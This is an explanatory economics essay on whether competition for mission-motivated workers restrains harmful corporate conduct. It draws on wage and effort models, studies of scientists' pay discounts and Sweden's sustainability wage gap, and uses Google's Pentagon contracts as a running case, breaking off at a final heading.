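# Does competition for mission-motivated workers restrain harmful corporate conduct?

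## How could competition for workers restrain a company?

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take the company out of Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used artificial intelligence to analyze drone footage. They said Google should not be in "the business of war." They also predicted that Google's involvement would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (The Washington Times, 2018).

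Some workers, called mission-motivated, gain or lose satisfaction from what their employer does, apart from what it pays them. If they are scarce and a rival would hire them, a company that takes on work they think harmful must pay them more, lose them or drop the work. Competition for staff would then push companies toward restraint, meaning a choice to forgo profitable conduct because it harms others, even without a regulator or a conscientious executive. The argument is strongest where few people can do the work and several employers want them. The obvious current case is research at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

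### What disreputable work costs an employer

The wage side of the argument goes back at least to Adam Smith (1776). In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations*, he listed five circumstances that make pay differ between trades. The first was how agreeable the work is, which for Smith included how dirty, hard, or disgraceful it was. The butcher's trade was "a brutal and an odious business," and in most places it paid better than most ordinary trades. The public executioner, whose job Smith thought the most detestable of all, earned more for the work he did than anyone in an ordinary trade. People in honorable professions, by contrast, received part of their reward in esteem, and Smith thought they were generally underpaid as a result.

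In economics, a compensating differential is a difference in pay that makes up for a pleasant or unpleasant feature of a job. One kind is the immorality premium, the extra pay an employer must offer because workers see its business as wrong. Another is the mission discount, the pay workers give up to work for an employer whose mission they share.

Smith's opera singers come closest to the Google case. He attributed their "exorbitant rewards" to the rarity of their talent and to public contempt for using it to earn money. Many people had such talents but disdained to use them that way. Smith predicted that if opinion softened, more of them would apply and the pay would quickly fall. However, his examples give little support to the idea that wages will restrain employers. Eighteenth-century Britain still had operas, butchers and hangings, because people were willing to pay the higher wages.

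Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put Smith's reasoning into a short model. A worker accepts a job if

w − c − θm ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is what the effort costs the worker, m is how immoral people think the work is, and θ is how much this particular worker minds. On the right, u is the outside option, the best alternative the worker has if he or she leaves or refuses. It follows that the lowest wage the worker will take is u + c + θm. Someone who does not care at all has a θ of zero and asks for nothing extra.

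If a firm pays everyone the same wage, that wage must be high enough to attract the marginal worker, the last one it needs to hire. A firm with 1,000 posts fills them first with the people who mind its conduct least. If it can find 1,000 qualified people who hardly mind, it pays almost no premium, however strongly everyone else in the profession feels. A survey of engineers' average opinion is therefore a poor guide to what an employer will have to pay. Schneider and colleagues mention some signs that firms do run into reluctant applicants. Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data, and in 2015 British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International both thought the recruiting trouble their image caused was serious enough to disclose to regulators and shareholders. This evidence is anecdotal, as the three economists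 acknowledge.

### From an objection to a change of course

A higher wage bill is still some way from better conduct. For competition to restrain a firm, all of the following have to hold:

1. Workers care about the firm's conduct.
2. They can observe it.
3. They have an outside option at a more restrained employer.
4. Enough of them leave, refuse to join or demand more pay.
5. The cost to the firm exceeds its profit from the harmful conduct.
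6. Managers change course.

Any of these links can fail, and each needs evidence of its own.

Workers demand extra pay for a company's conduct only if they themselves dislike it, and people disagree about what is harmful. An engineer who regards military work as a duty would count Project Maven in Google's favor. If nobody on the staff minds a harm, it adds nothing to the wage bill, however bad it is for people outside the company.

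Workers also cannot react to what they do not know about. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." A Google DeepMind researcher interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that many staff had not heard of the deal because the company never clearly told them. Even those who had heard of it could not see what the military would do with the models.

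A worker deciding whether to leave compares the current job with the best outside option. If that option is a rival that does the same thing, the worker's objection applies there too, so the θm term cancels from both sides of the inequality and the worker has no moral reason to move. By May 2026, according to Nolan, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, and only Anthropic had refused. A single restrained employer can take only as many people as it has posts to fill, which is probably far fewer than the number who object across the six large companies that accepted.

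Whether enough workers act, and whether their action costs the company enough to restrain it, depends on how easily the company can replace them and how it sets pay. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and a contract that would bring in $20 million a year in profit. Suppose also that 300 of the engineers object to the contract, and each would want another $50,000 a year to stay.

- If the company can hire 300 equally good engineers who do not mind, it bears only the expense of hiring and training them, and it will probably take the contract.
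- If it cannot replace the objectors but can pay them separately, it owes them $15 million and still takes the contract.
- If it has to pay all 1,000 engineers alike, the bill comes to $50 million and the contract is no longer worth having.

The objectors feel exactly the same in each case. (Paying them separately is harder than it looks, since engineers who do not mind have every reason to pretend that they do.)

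A company deciding whether to refuse a contract also has to consider the other business it could lose. Nolan reports that after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defense contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a "supply chain risk." Anthropic has challenged that designation in court.

Managers also have to notice the cost of losing workers and applicants before they can respond to it. Revenue from a contract appears in the accounts, but there is no record of the graduates who never applied, and people who resign usually have several reasons. So a firm could lose money on a harmful contract for years without its managers realizing. They could also make the opposite mistake and give in to a loud protest when hardly anyone would have quit.

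### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. For a worker, exit means leaving the firm or refusing to join it, and voice means trying to change it from within, for example by petitioning or arguing with a manager. Google employees used voice when they wrote their letter, and in its sentence about talent they warned of exit.

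Hirschman saw that the possibility of exit can make voice more effective. A manager loses nothing by ignoring a complaint from someone who will stay regardless, but may lose an employee who has a good offer elsewhere. The manager has to believe the threat to leave, which in the model above means believing that w − c − θm has fallen below u. The threat also has to be conditional, because the manager gains nothing by giving way to a worker who will leave anyway.

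An employee who carries out the threat to resign, however, stops arguing inside the firm. The first to go are likely to be the ones who minded most, so the remaining staff may well be quieter. Hirschman himself worried that voice can weaken where exit is easy. Some later writers have concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa disagrees in *Taking Voice Seriously*, arguing that people whose exit is constrained have a reason to act together, and that their collective voice does more than signal dissatisfaction. That argument comes from a debate about who supplies public goods, so we can only guess how far it applies to well-paid engineers. If it does apply, employees tied to a company by unvested shares might organize harder even though their threat to quit is weaker.

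In 2018, many Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, but few resigned. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* put the number of resignations at around a dozen and the number of signatures on the protest letter at more than 4,000. A company of Google's size can replace a dozen people. Yet Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that it let the contract lapse in the hope of heading off an employee rebellion. If the labor market played a part in that decision, it was mostly because managers feared further resignations.

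### Why it matters for corporate purpose

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that a corporate executive is the agent of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on a social cause than the firm's own interest justifies is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees without being elected to do so. But he accepted spending that pays for itself. For example, a company that improves the town where it is a major employer may attract better staff and cut its wage bill. Friedman regarded this as self-interest, and talk of social responsibility as a cloak for it. By the same reasoning, if staff make harmful conduct expensive enough, even a firm that pursues only profit has a reason for restraint, and its shareholders have no grounds for complaint. This holds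 whether or not companies should serve any purpose beyond profit.

Friedman's essay says that an individual whose conscience tells him to refuse to work for a particular corporation is spending his own money, time or energy, and that such responsibilities belong to individuals, not business. But Friedman also expected scrupulous firms to lose workers if their good works came out of employees' pay, because those employees could leave for less scrupulous employers. Competition for workers can therefore encourage or discourage restraint, depending on whom the firm has to hire. Restraint that lowers wages drives staff away if the marginal worker mainly wants money, while giving up restraint drives them away if the marginal worker cares about the harm.

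### Three claims, and what would support each

The phrase "compete for talent" makes it easy to confuse three claims: that workers value a company's mission, that companies are worse off if they lose that mission, and that companies behave better as a result.

The easiest claim to show is that workers value mission. Researchers can look for people who accepted a lower salary to work for a cause, or run an experiment that offers people a choice between jobs. But such a finding is about the workers in the study, and it does not show whether any firm needs to hire them.

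Showing that losing their mission hurts firms requires evidence about the firms themselves, including what they offer workers, how long their posts stay empty, and how good their hires are. Even a firm that is hurt can continue the same conduct. The tobacco companies that told shareholders about their recruiting trouble went on selling cigarettes.

People outside the labor market mainly care whether firms behave better, and wages are an unreliable measure of this. A company that expects to pay an immorality premium, and stays out of the harmful business to avoid it, has the same payroll as it would if its workers did not care. The effect on conduct could therefore be strongest where wage data show no premium. The evidence has to come from decisions, such as a contract that managers turned down or a policy they rewrote, and from signs that they acted for fear of losing staff. Their motive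 is hard to establish because customers, journalists and legislators are often pressing for the same change at the same time.

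## Why can a firm with a shared mission pay less, and what does it lose by dropping the mission?

A firm that abandons its mission can lose money even if nobody resigns, because employees who no longer believe in the work may put less effort into it. Besley and Ghatak give a simple model of this loss in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They mostly had schools, hospitals, charities and public agencies in mind, but thought the same reasoning applied to "socially responsible" companies such as the Body Shop.

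### Effort, bonus and mission

An employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses how much effort, e, to put in, and e is also the probability of success. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit is more tiring than the last. Success is worth π to the employer and gives a worker who shares the mission satisfaction worth θ. (In the earlier wage model, θ instead measured how much a worker minds harm.) If the project fails, neither side gets anything from it.

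The employer can see the result but not the effort, so it offers performance pay, which is a fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The fixed wage cannot go below a floor, since the worker has no savings to live on if the project fails. The employer sets the fixed wage at this floor because a higher one would not make anyone try harder.

The worker then chooses e to maximize

e(b + θ) − e²/2

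on top of the fixed wage. A little more effort brings in b + θ and costs e, so the worker stops where

e = b + θ.

A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of satisfaction have the same effect on effort, but the employer pays only for the bonus. It chooses b to maximize

(π − b)(b + θ)

minus the fixed wage. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less of each success. The best compromise is

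b = (π − θ)/2.

Effort is then (π + θ)/2, and the employer's payoff is ((π + θ)/2)², minus the fixed wage.

These formulas require that the employer value success more than the worker does. If the worker values it more, the best bonus is zero and effort is θ. The formulas also require that the worker's outside option be worth no more than the fixed wage plus (π + θ)²/8. If it is worth more, the employer has to match it. Besley and Ghatak also assume that π + θ is below 1, so that no probability in the model can reach 1.

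Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer, and set the wage floor at zero to keep the arithmetic short. With a worker who does not care about the mission, the best bonus is 0.4, effort is 0.4 and the employer's payoff is 0.16. With a worker who gets satisfaction of 0.2 from success, the bonus falls to 0.3, effort rises to 0.5 and the payoff is 0.25. (Here π + θ is exactly 1, on the edge of what the paper allows, but effort is only half that and the formulas still work.)

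The employer gains 0.09 from the shared mission, of which 0.08 comes from more frequent success and only 0.01 from lower expected pay. The bonus is smaller, but the worker earns it more often, so expected pay only falls from 0.16 to 0.15. The worker is better off too, with a payoff of 0.125 instead of 0.08. So when workers have few alternatives, a study of pay alone would miss most of what a mission is worth to an employer.

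### How profitable does harmful conduct have to be?

The following illustration extends Besley and Ghatak's model to harmful conduct, which they did not write about. Suppose a firm can do something harmful that raises the value of success from π to π + g, but its staff then lose all their satisfaction in the work. The firm's payoff changes from ((π + θ)/2)² to ((π + g)/2)². It gains from the harmful conduct only if g is greater than θ, which is 0.2 in the example.

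At exactly g = 0.2, the firm gets the same effort as before, 0.5, but has to offer a bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Its expected pay bill rises by 0.1, so all the extra revenue from the harmful conduct, also 0.1, goes to compensating staff for doing a job they no longer believe in.

The threshold depends heavily on the share of staff who are motivated. If half are, and the firm can tell who they are and pay them accordingly, its average payoff before the change is 0.205, and harmful conduct is profitable once g exceeds about 0.11. If one in ten is motivated, the threshold is about 0.02.

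In this model, every motivated employee matters, because each works less hard once the firm drops the mission. In the argument about wages, only the marginal worker's attitude affects what the firm pays. The loss of effort also doesn't depend on employees having better offers elsewhere, so a firm that abandons restraint could suffer it even in a slump, when nobody dares to quit.

The ability to replace staff still matters if they actively dislike the new business. If its success gives them a dissatisfaction of 0.1, the firm needs g to exceed 0.3 to keep them. If it can hire indifferent people on the same terms, g only needs to exceed 0.2. But the new hires won't supply the free effort that staff gave when they believed in the work.

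As in the wage argument, harm to outsiders costs the firm something only if its staff know about it and mind it.

An employer can compromise on its mission instead of keeping it whole or dropping it. Besley and Ghatak also consider a mission that can lie anywhere on a scale, such as how religious a school's curriculum should be. The employer and the worker each have an ideal point, and their satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from it. If they can write the mission into a contract, the best choice in this example is halfway between their ideals. A small move from the employer's ideal toward the worker's barely lowers the employer's satisfaction and raises the worker's by much more. By this reasoning, a profit-seeking company would make some concessions to its staff even if no one protested.

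It is hard to hold an employer to the mission it promised. If the contract cannot specify the mission, the employer will choose the one it prefers after hiring. Besley and Ghatak suggest that nonprofit status, or a board of trustees that guards the mission, might reassure recruits who fear this. Two decades later, *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (Ghatak 2026) still listed the credibility of such commitments among the field's open questions.

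### What competition adds

Besley and Ghatak then extend the model from one employer and one worker to many of each. Each employer either cares only about money or has one of two missions, and each worker either cares only about money or favors one of those missions. They look for a stable arrangement, in which no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners and making a deal with each other. They prove that in any such arrangement, workers end up with employers of their own kind. A worker and an employer who share a mission produce more together than a mismatched pair, so the employer can always outbid a rival that does not share it.

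This sorting changes which firms would lose from harmful conduct. If half the workers at each of two firms are motivated, each firm needs a g of about 0.11 before harmful conduct pays. If the workers then re-sort so that all the motivated ones are at the first firm, its threshold rises to 0.2 and the second firm's drops to zero, so any profitable harm is worthwhile for the second firm. Competition for workers has made one firm more restrained and the other less so, and whether total harm falls depends on which firm has the opportunity to do it.

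Some experimental evidence suggests that people work harder for a cause they have chosen. *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* (Jeworrek 2022) reports a field experiment with 246 short-term workers. Those who chose to work for a social cause performed about half a standard deviation better than those randomly assigned to the same job, a large difference. Among the assigned workers, the cause improved performance only for people with a prosocial attitude. But the advantage of having chosen was not limited to any particular group, so sorting idealists into the right jobs may not fully explain it.

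Competition also gives workers better outside options. When purely commercial employers are short of staff, they bid against each other until workers receive the full value of what they produce. If success is worth 0.6 to these employers, they pay a bonus of 0.6, which gives a worker a payoff of 0.18, more than the 0.125 that the mission employer had been providing. To match this, the mission employer has to raise its bonus until the bonus and the worker's satisfaction together come to 0.6.

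| Labor market | Satisfaction from mission | Bonus | Effort | Expected pay | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Few alternatives | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Rivals short of staff | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Rivals short of staff | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the tight market, effort is the same with or without the mission, so the firm's whole benefit from the mission is lower pay. It pays a third less than it would without the mission, which is the familiar form of the mission discount. A firm also has the most to lose in this market, because dropping the mission for no gain would cut its payoff by half, compared with about a third when workers have few alternatives.

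A shortage of workers makes a mission more valuable to the firm, but in this model it does not raise the threshold for harmful conduct. That conduct is still profitable when g exceeds 0.2, because the extra profit and the lost satisfaction both apply to the same number of successes. Sorting does raise the threshold, because it increases the share of the staff who care about the mission.

### The same force can block good changes

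The rule that a firm will make a change only if π + θ rises applies even to beneficial changes. Besley and Ghatak use it to explain why public agencies so often resist reform. An agency will reject a reform that raises π by 0.1 but lowers θ by 0.15, even if the reform would help the people the agency serves. The better an organization and its staff are matched, the more the organization loses by changing its mission, so matching can entrench old habits. Besley and Ghatak add that critics make similar complaints about religious organizations and advocacy groups. In a company with a mission, the staff's attachment likewise protects whatever they believe in, whether or not it is good for outsiders.

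Besley and Ghatak use their model to interpret the history of British public services. In their account, Margaret Thatcher's attempts to change the mission of public agencies lowered motivation in the 1980s, but unemployment was high, so the agencies had little need to change how they paid people. When full employment returned in the 1990s and private wages rose, the public sector began to consider private-style incentives. They did not test this interpretation, though the timing fits the model.

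They also expect the cost of changing a mission to shrink over time. Morale falls while the old staff remain, then recovers as the organization recruits people who prefer the new direction. This weakens workers' ability to restrain a firm. Suppose a company moves into military work and its engineers lose their satisfaction of 0.2. If it can eventually replace them with engineers who get the same satisfaction from national defense, any positive g makes the move worthwhile in the long run, and the only obstacle is the cost of the transition. Workers can more reliably restrain conduct that hardly anyone would be proud of, such as hiding a product's defects, because the firm can't recruit replacements who are enthusiastic about it.

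Later work suggests that a lost mission can be hard to recover. Ghatak's lecture summarizes a 2025 model by Besley, Ghatak and Xu in which new recruits arrive caring only about money, and some learn to care about the mission from their colleagues. Motivated staff make a mission more profitable, and keeping the mission produces more motivated staff. A firm therefore does best to keep its mission permanently only if its share of motivated workers starts above a critical level. This holds even if a firm below that level would earn more in the long run with a fully motivated workforce. Two firms in the same business can thus make opposite choices because they started with different shares of motivated workers. An impatient firm may also drop its mission too early, and Ghatak notes that a regulation binding such a firm to a social goal could raise its long-run profits.

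### Which firm gets the ablest workers?

The 2005 model assumes that all workers are equally good and that everyone can see what they care about. Real employers can't be certain of a worker's ability or motivation. *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2019) studies a nonprofit and a for-profit firm that compete for workers when only the workers know their own ability and motivation. Ability is either high or low, while motivation varies continuously and is independent of ability. Some people want to work for the nonprofit because it gives up part of its revenue for a cause. Barigozzi and Burani say the same equations can describe a for-profit company that sacrifices revenue for social responsibility.

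At each level of ability, the most motivated workers join the nonprofit. The firm that earns more from an extra unit of work can offer the most able workers more money, so it hires a larger share of them than of the less able. A nonprofit can earn more if customers pay more for its services or if it is more productive. But a nonprofit with ordinary prices and technology earns less because it gives up revenue.

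To see the effect on pay, suppose in the paper's formulas that a unit of work earns the for-profit firm 2 and the nonprofit 1.5. Suppose also that a high-ability worker needs x²/2 in pay to make up for doing x units of work, and a low-ability worker needs one and a half times as much. The for-profit firm then hires about 63 percent of the high-ability workers and 53 percent of the low-ability ones. A high-ability worker earns 3.375 there and 1.875 at the nonprofit, a gap of 1.5. Of that gap, 0.625 is a mission discount, and the other 0.875 makes up for the heavier workload at the for-profit firm. Treating the whole gap as a mission discount would overstate the discount more than twofold.

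Comparing average pay would be even more misleading, because the two firms employ different mixes of ability. The error can also go the other way, because if the nonprofit has a large enough revenue advantage, it pays more than the for-profit firm even though its staff are still giving up pay for its mission. This may be why some studies find higher pay at nonprofits and others find higher pay at for-profit employers.

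The sorting can become more extreme when firms can't observe workers' ability. If the two levels of ability are close together and the firms' revenues are far apart, the poorer firm has to deter less able applicants from posing as able. It does this by attaching an inefficiently heavy workload to the job meant for able workers, which drives some of those workers away. Barigozzi and Burani warn that in the limit the poorer firm's supply of able workers might approach zero. In their model, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of bonuses, competition for the most able workers also raises everyone's salary.

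If harmful conduct brings in more revenue per unit of work, a firm that engages in it can outbid a more restrained rival for able workers, even as its own most motivated workers leave. The restrained firm would have loyal staff who accept less pay, but perhaps too few of the most able. How serious this is depends on whether able workers care more than others about what their employer does. Barigozzi and Burani assume that able workers do not care more. The experiments they cite are inconclusive, with some hints that the most able do.

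The two models also differ over the source of workers' satisfaction. In Besley and Ghatak's model it comes from the project's success, while in Barigozzi and Burani's it comes from working at the nonprofit, however much one does there. If Barigozzi and Burani's assumption is used in Besley and Ghatak's model, and workers have few alternatives, the mission no longer affects effort. The employer gets 0.16 with or without the mission, so it loses nothing by dropping it. It loses only once its workers can go elsewhere. Under this assumption, competition for workers is essential to the argument, whereas in the original model it only adds to a loss the firm would suffer anyway.

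The evidence on whether a charitable cause makes people work harder is mixed. Barigozzi and Burani cite a field experiment by Tonin and Vlassopoulos in which data-entry workers could earn money for a charity by working harder. Men did not work harder, and women did so only slightly. They also cite a laboratory study by Fehrler and Kosfeld, which found no effect of charitable giving on effort. Jeworrek did find an effect, at least among people who chose the cause themselves. Employees of a company with a strong mission have usually chosen it, so that experiment is the closer comparison. But we can learn little from a short-term job about how someone reacts when a firm changes after they have worked there for five years.

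### When does a firm choose to have a mission?

Firms also choose whether to adopt a mission, and they take their rivals into account when they do. Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer (2025), in *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors*, model two firms that each make this choice and then compete for both workers and customers, with services such as nursing homes in mind. A mission adds a fixed amount to the cost of serving each customer. It also makes motivated workers enjoy their jobs more and accept lower wages, and it gives customers better service. Each firm cares only about profit and adopts a mission only if doing so increases it.

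The two firms earn the same profit whether both adopt a mission or neither does. Having a mission lowers wages and raises costs, but when both firms have one, they pass both differences on to customers through their prices. A firm can profit from a mission only if its rival doesn't have one. In the three economists' numerical examples, each firm earns 50 when the two make the same choice. The table shows their profits when only one adopts a mission, and what happens as a result.

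| Extra cost per customer | Profit of the firm with a mission | Profit of the firm without | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 37 | Both adopt |
| 3.5 | 57 | 52 | One adopts |
| 4 | 42 | 70 | Neither adopts |

When a mission costs little, a firm without one earns only 37 if its rival has one, so it adopts one too. When a mission costs a lot, neither firm wants to be the first to adopt one. At costs in between, one firm adopts a mission and hires the most motivated workers, while the other settles for the rest. The extra cost of a mission works much like g, the profit a firm forgoes by staying restrained. A modest increase in that cost is enough to leave a market with no restrained firms instead of two.

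The middle case shows that competition for motivated workers does not always spread restraint through an industry. One employer can profit from being principled because the others are not. From the outside, Anthropic's lone refusal of the Pentagon's terms could look like an example, although a model of two nursing homes cannot establish why Anthropic refused.

Barigozzi and colleagues also find that firms may adopt missions when society would be better off without them. In the example where both firms adopt one, total welfare is 1,062, against 1,082 if neither had. The missions please the workers and improve the service, but the benefit to everyone else is too small to justify the cost. When that benefit is larger, too few firms may adopt a mission. In both cases, the firms ignore the effect on everyone else when they decide.

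The model also assumes that workers value a mission just as much when the firm has adopted it for profit, but real workers may not. IZA World of Labor's *Are workers motivated by the greater good?*, a review of the evidence, concludes that social responsibility can backfire when people see it as a means to some other end. A firm that takes up a cause to recruit more cheaply may therefore get a smaller wage discount than it hoped for, and would have less to lose by dropping the cause later.

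## Do scientists and engineers accept lower pay for a mission they share?

Some biologists looking for their first permanent job can choose between a company that lets them publish their findings and one that keeps its research secret. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, used such choices to measure a mission discount. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates, most of them finishing postdoctoral fellowships, and studied the 66 who had at least two offers of research jobs, 166 offers in all. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less.

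### Why compare offers to the same person?

A simple comparison of salaries would have hidden this discount, because firms with a strong interest in science tend to hire the most able scientists, who can get high pay anywhere. When Stern made that comparison with his own data, the offers that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Suppose an outstanding biologist can earn $75,000 at a firm that allows publishing or $100,000 at one that forbids it, while an average biologist can earn $45,000 or $60,000. Either would take a 25 percent pay cut by choosing the firm that allows publishing. If the outstanding biologist makes that choice and the average one takes the higher salary, a salary survey will show $75,000 at the firm that allows publishing and $60,000 at the one that forbids it, so publishing will seem to come with higher pay. Comparing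 the offers each person received avoids this mistake.

Economists often control for differences in ability by following people who change jobs. But these people were often badly matched to their old jobs, so they may not be typical. Most of the biologists Stern studied had not yet chosen a job, and he could see the offers they would turn down as well as the one they would take.

The discount may understate how much scientists value publishing. A firm whose researchers take part in open science may learn of new discoveries sooner, and it may share some of that benefit with them through higher pay. Stern could observe only the net effect on pay.

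Stern's evidence is weaker than the 25 percent figure suggests. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When he left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. But other measures of scientific freedom were also linked to lower pay. Outside universities, employers with the strongest incentives to publish offered about 20 percent less than those with the weakest. And when Stern asked people to rank their offers by freedom to choose projects, only 16 of 53 put their best-paid offer first, compared with about 21 expected by chance.

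Stern calculated that if salaries make up two-thirds of a company's research budget, paying scientists 20 percent less lets it employ nearly 15 percent more of them for the same money.

### A taste for science and a taste for harmless conduct

Stern measured researchers' taste for science, meaning the value they place on publishing, getting credit from their peers and pursuing their own questions. This differs from a preference for employers that avoid doing harm. A tobacco company could satisfy its chemists' taste for science by letting them publish everything they find, without making its cigarettes any safer.

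Scientists' taste for science can even conflict with corporate restraint. Suppose a company discovers that its research would help someone make a dangerous virus, and keeps the details secret. A biologist who wants to publish will ask for more money to work there. An AI lab that withholds a method because others could misuse it has the same problem. Competition for people with a taste for science would penalize both employers for being careful.

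Later research also shows that scientists differ widely in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. A firm that wants secrecy can hire these scientists at almost no premium.

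Abler scientists, however, wanted more money to give up publishing, so a firm that saves on wages by hiring those who ask for less may end up with a weaker research staff. Barigozzi and Burani, by contrast, assume that able workers care no more about an employer's mission than others do. Sauermann and Roach asked only about publishing, but if abler workers also wanted more money to work for a firm that behaves harmfully, a firm that abandoned restraint would have the most trouble hiring the people it most wanted.

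Sauermann and Roach also found that people value publishing for different reasons. Some want to contribute to science, while others accept a lower salary now as an investment in a better job later. They warn that the latter may demand higher pay in the future or leave. Stern tried to account for this by asking how each offer would affect the person's career, and the pay discount remained.

Sauermann and Roach later widened the research to more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, and reported in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) that some were unwilling to give up publishing. But people with a strong taste for science are less likely to want a company job in the first place. In *A taste for science?* (2010), the same researchers found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared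 more about salary.

### What AI researchers gave up when they left universities

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their earnings. Those who left academia for industry earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between academic jobs, and they published 65 percent fewer papers a year.

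Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar drop in publishing among computer scientists who joined one of six large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Five years after the move, these scientists were publishing 57 percent less than those who had taken tenure-track university posts.

This fits Stern's result, since the people who gave up publishing got more money. But the 63 percent raise reflects more than the loss of publishing. Companies also have far more computing power than universities, which many AI researchers would count as a benefit, and they may earn more from a researcher's work. At most, the figure suggests an upper limit for those who left, since a raise of that size was evidently enough to make up for everything they lost by leaving. The people who stayed may have wanted more, or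 may never have had an offer.

Companies have increasingly been able to offer AI researchers enough pay to outweigh any preference they have for open science. Akcigit and colleagues found that 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. The study did not measure what the researchers thought of their new employers' conduct.

### Lower pay at cleaner employers in Sweden

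Pollution harms outsiders, so evidence that workers accept less pay from cleaner employers bears more directly on whether competition for workers restrains harmful conduct. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) looked for such evidence in official records covering Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017.

Krueger and colleagues first surveyed 300 people online to learn which industries people regard as clean. Each person rated 30 of 95 sectors on a five-point scale from unsustainable to sustainable, so each sector received about 95 ratings. Social work, education and recycling came near the top, while oil extraction, coal mining and plastics manufacturing came at the bottom. The researchers counted the top fifth of sectors as sustainable.

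They then compared the pay of people in the same occupation and year, such as an accountant at a recycling company and one at a chemical manufacturer. They also adjusted for schooling, experience, family situation and location. Their main results are for men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests measure men's reasoning ability and traits such as persistence. Results for women were similar.

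| Comparison | Difference in pay |
|---|---|
| Sustainable sectors and all others | 8.4% less |
| The same, only for occupations found in almost every industry | 12.7% less |
| People who always worked in one kind of sector | 9.7% less |
| People who moved between the two kinds | 5.1% less |
| The firm with the best environmental rating and others in its industry | 4.1% less |
| The same, following individual workers over time | 1.6% less |
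| The same firm in a year of bad news about its conduct | 1.5% more |

The men in sustainable sectors had higher test scores than the men in other sectors, and more of them had a university degree (38 percent compared with 12 percent), so lower ability does not explain their lower pay.

Krueger and colleagues estimated the smaller gap among people who moved by following each person from job to job, which removes any lasting difference in ability. But the gap was still about 5 percent when they compared the same people without following them, so hidden differences in ability probably do not explain why it is smaller. A more likely reason is that people who move between the two kinds of sector care less about sustainability than people who spend their whole careers in one. The people who move may also be closer to the marginal worker. If so, 5 percent is a better guide than 8 to what an employer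 saves by being clean.

People sometimes change jobs because their lives have changed, as a new father might leave a recycling company because he needs more money. Krueger and colleagues therefore looked separately at people whose firms were about to lay off at least 30 percent of their staff. These workers had less control over when they moved, though they could still choose where to go. The gap among them was again about 5 percent.

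### Could something else explain the gap?

Clean industries may be pleasant to work in for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues had survey participants rate each sector's work-life balance, career opportunities, job security, physical demands, governance and social responsibility. After accounting for these ratings, they still found a pay gap of about 11 percent. They also tried official data on things like dismissals, sick leave and parental leave, which reduced the gap to 6.4 percent.

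In the Swedish records, people in sustainable sectors earned 7 to 10 percent less at every age examined from 30 to 55. They may accept low pay early on because they expect to catch up, but the gap did not close over those ages. Pay rose somewhat faster for those who stayed at one sustainable employer, but after more than ten years they still earned about 4 percent less.

In a separate labor survey, full-time workers in sustainable sectors were less likely than others to work under 40 hours a week, so shorter hours do not explain the lower pay either.

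The hardest explanation to rule out is that some dirty industries pay well because they are profitable. A mine or a car manufacturer might share its profits with its staff, so its accountants would earn more than a social-work provider's even if nobody cared about pollution. Krueger and colleagues reply that sustainability, if it affects performance at all, should make firms more profitable and raise wages. But this does not address industries that were both dirty and profitable to begin with.

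Comparisons within an industry are more convincing here because the competition argument is about a worker choosing between a firm and its direct rivals. They show smaller pay gaps. The firm with the best environmental rating in its industry paid 4.1 percent less than its peers, or 1.6 percent less when the comparison followed individual workers. However, the ratings mostly cover large listed companies, and few employees are likely to know them.

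Comparing pay at clean and dirty employers cannot show whether the clean ones pay below the normal rate or the dirty ones pay above it. That is a question for studies of industries that people regard as immoral. A worker choosing between a clean employer and a dirty one faces the same pay gap either way.

### What happened to pay after bad news?

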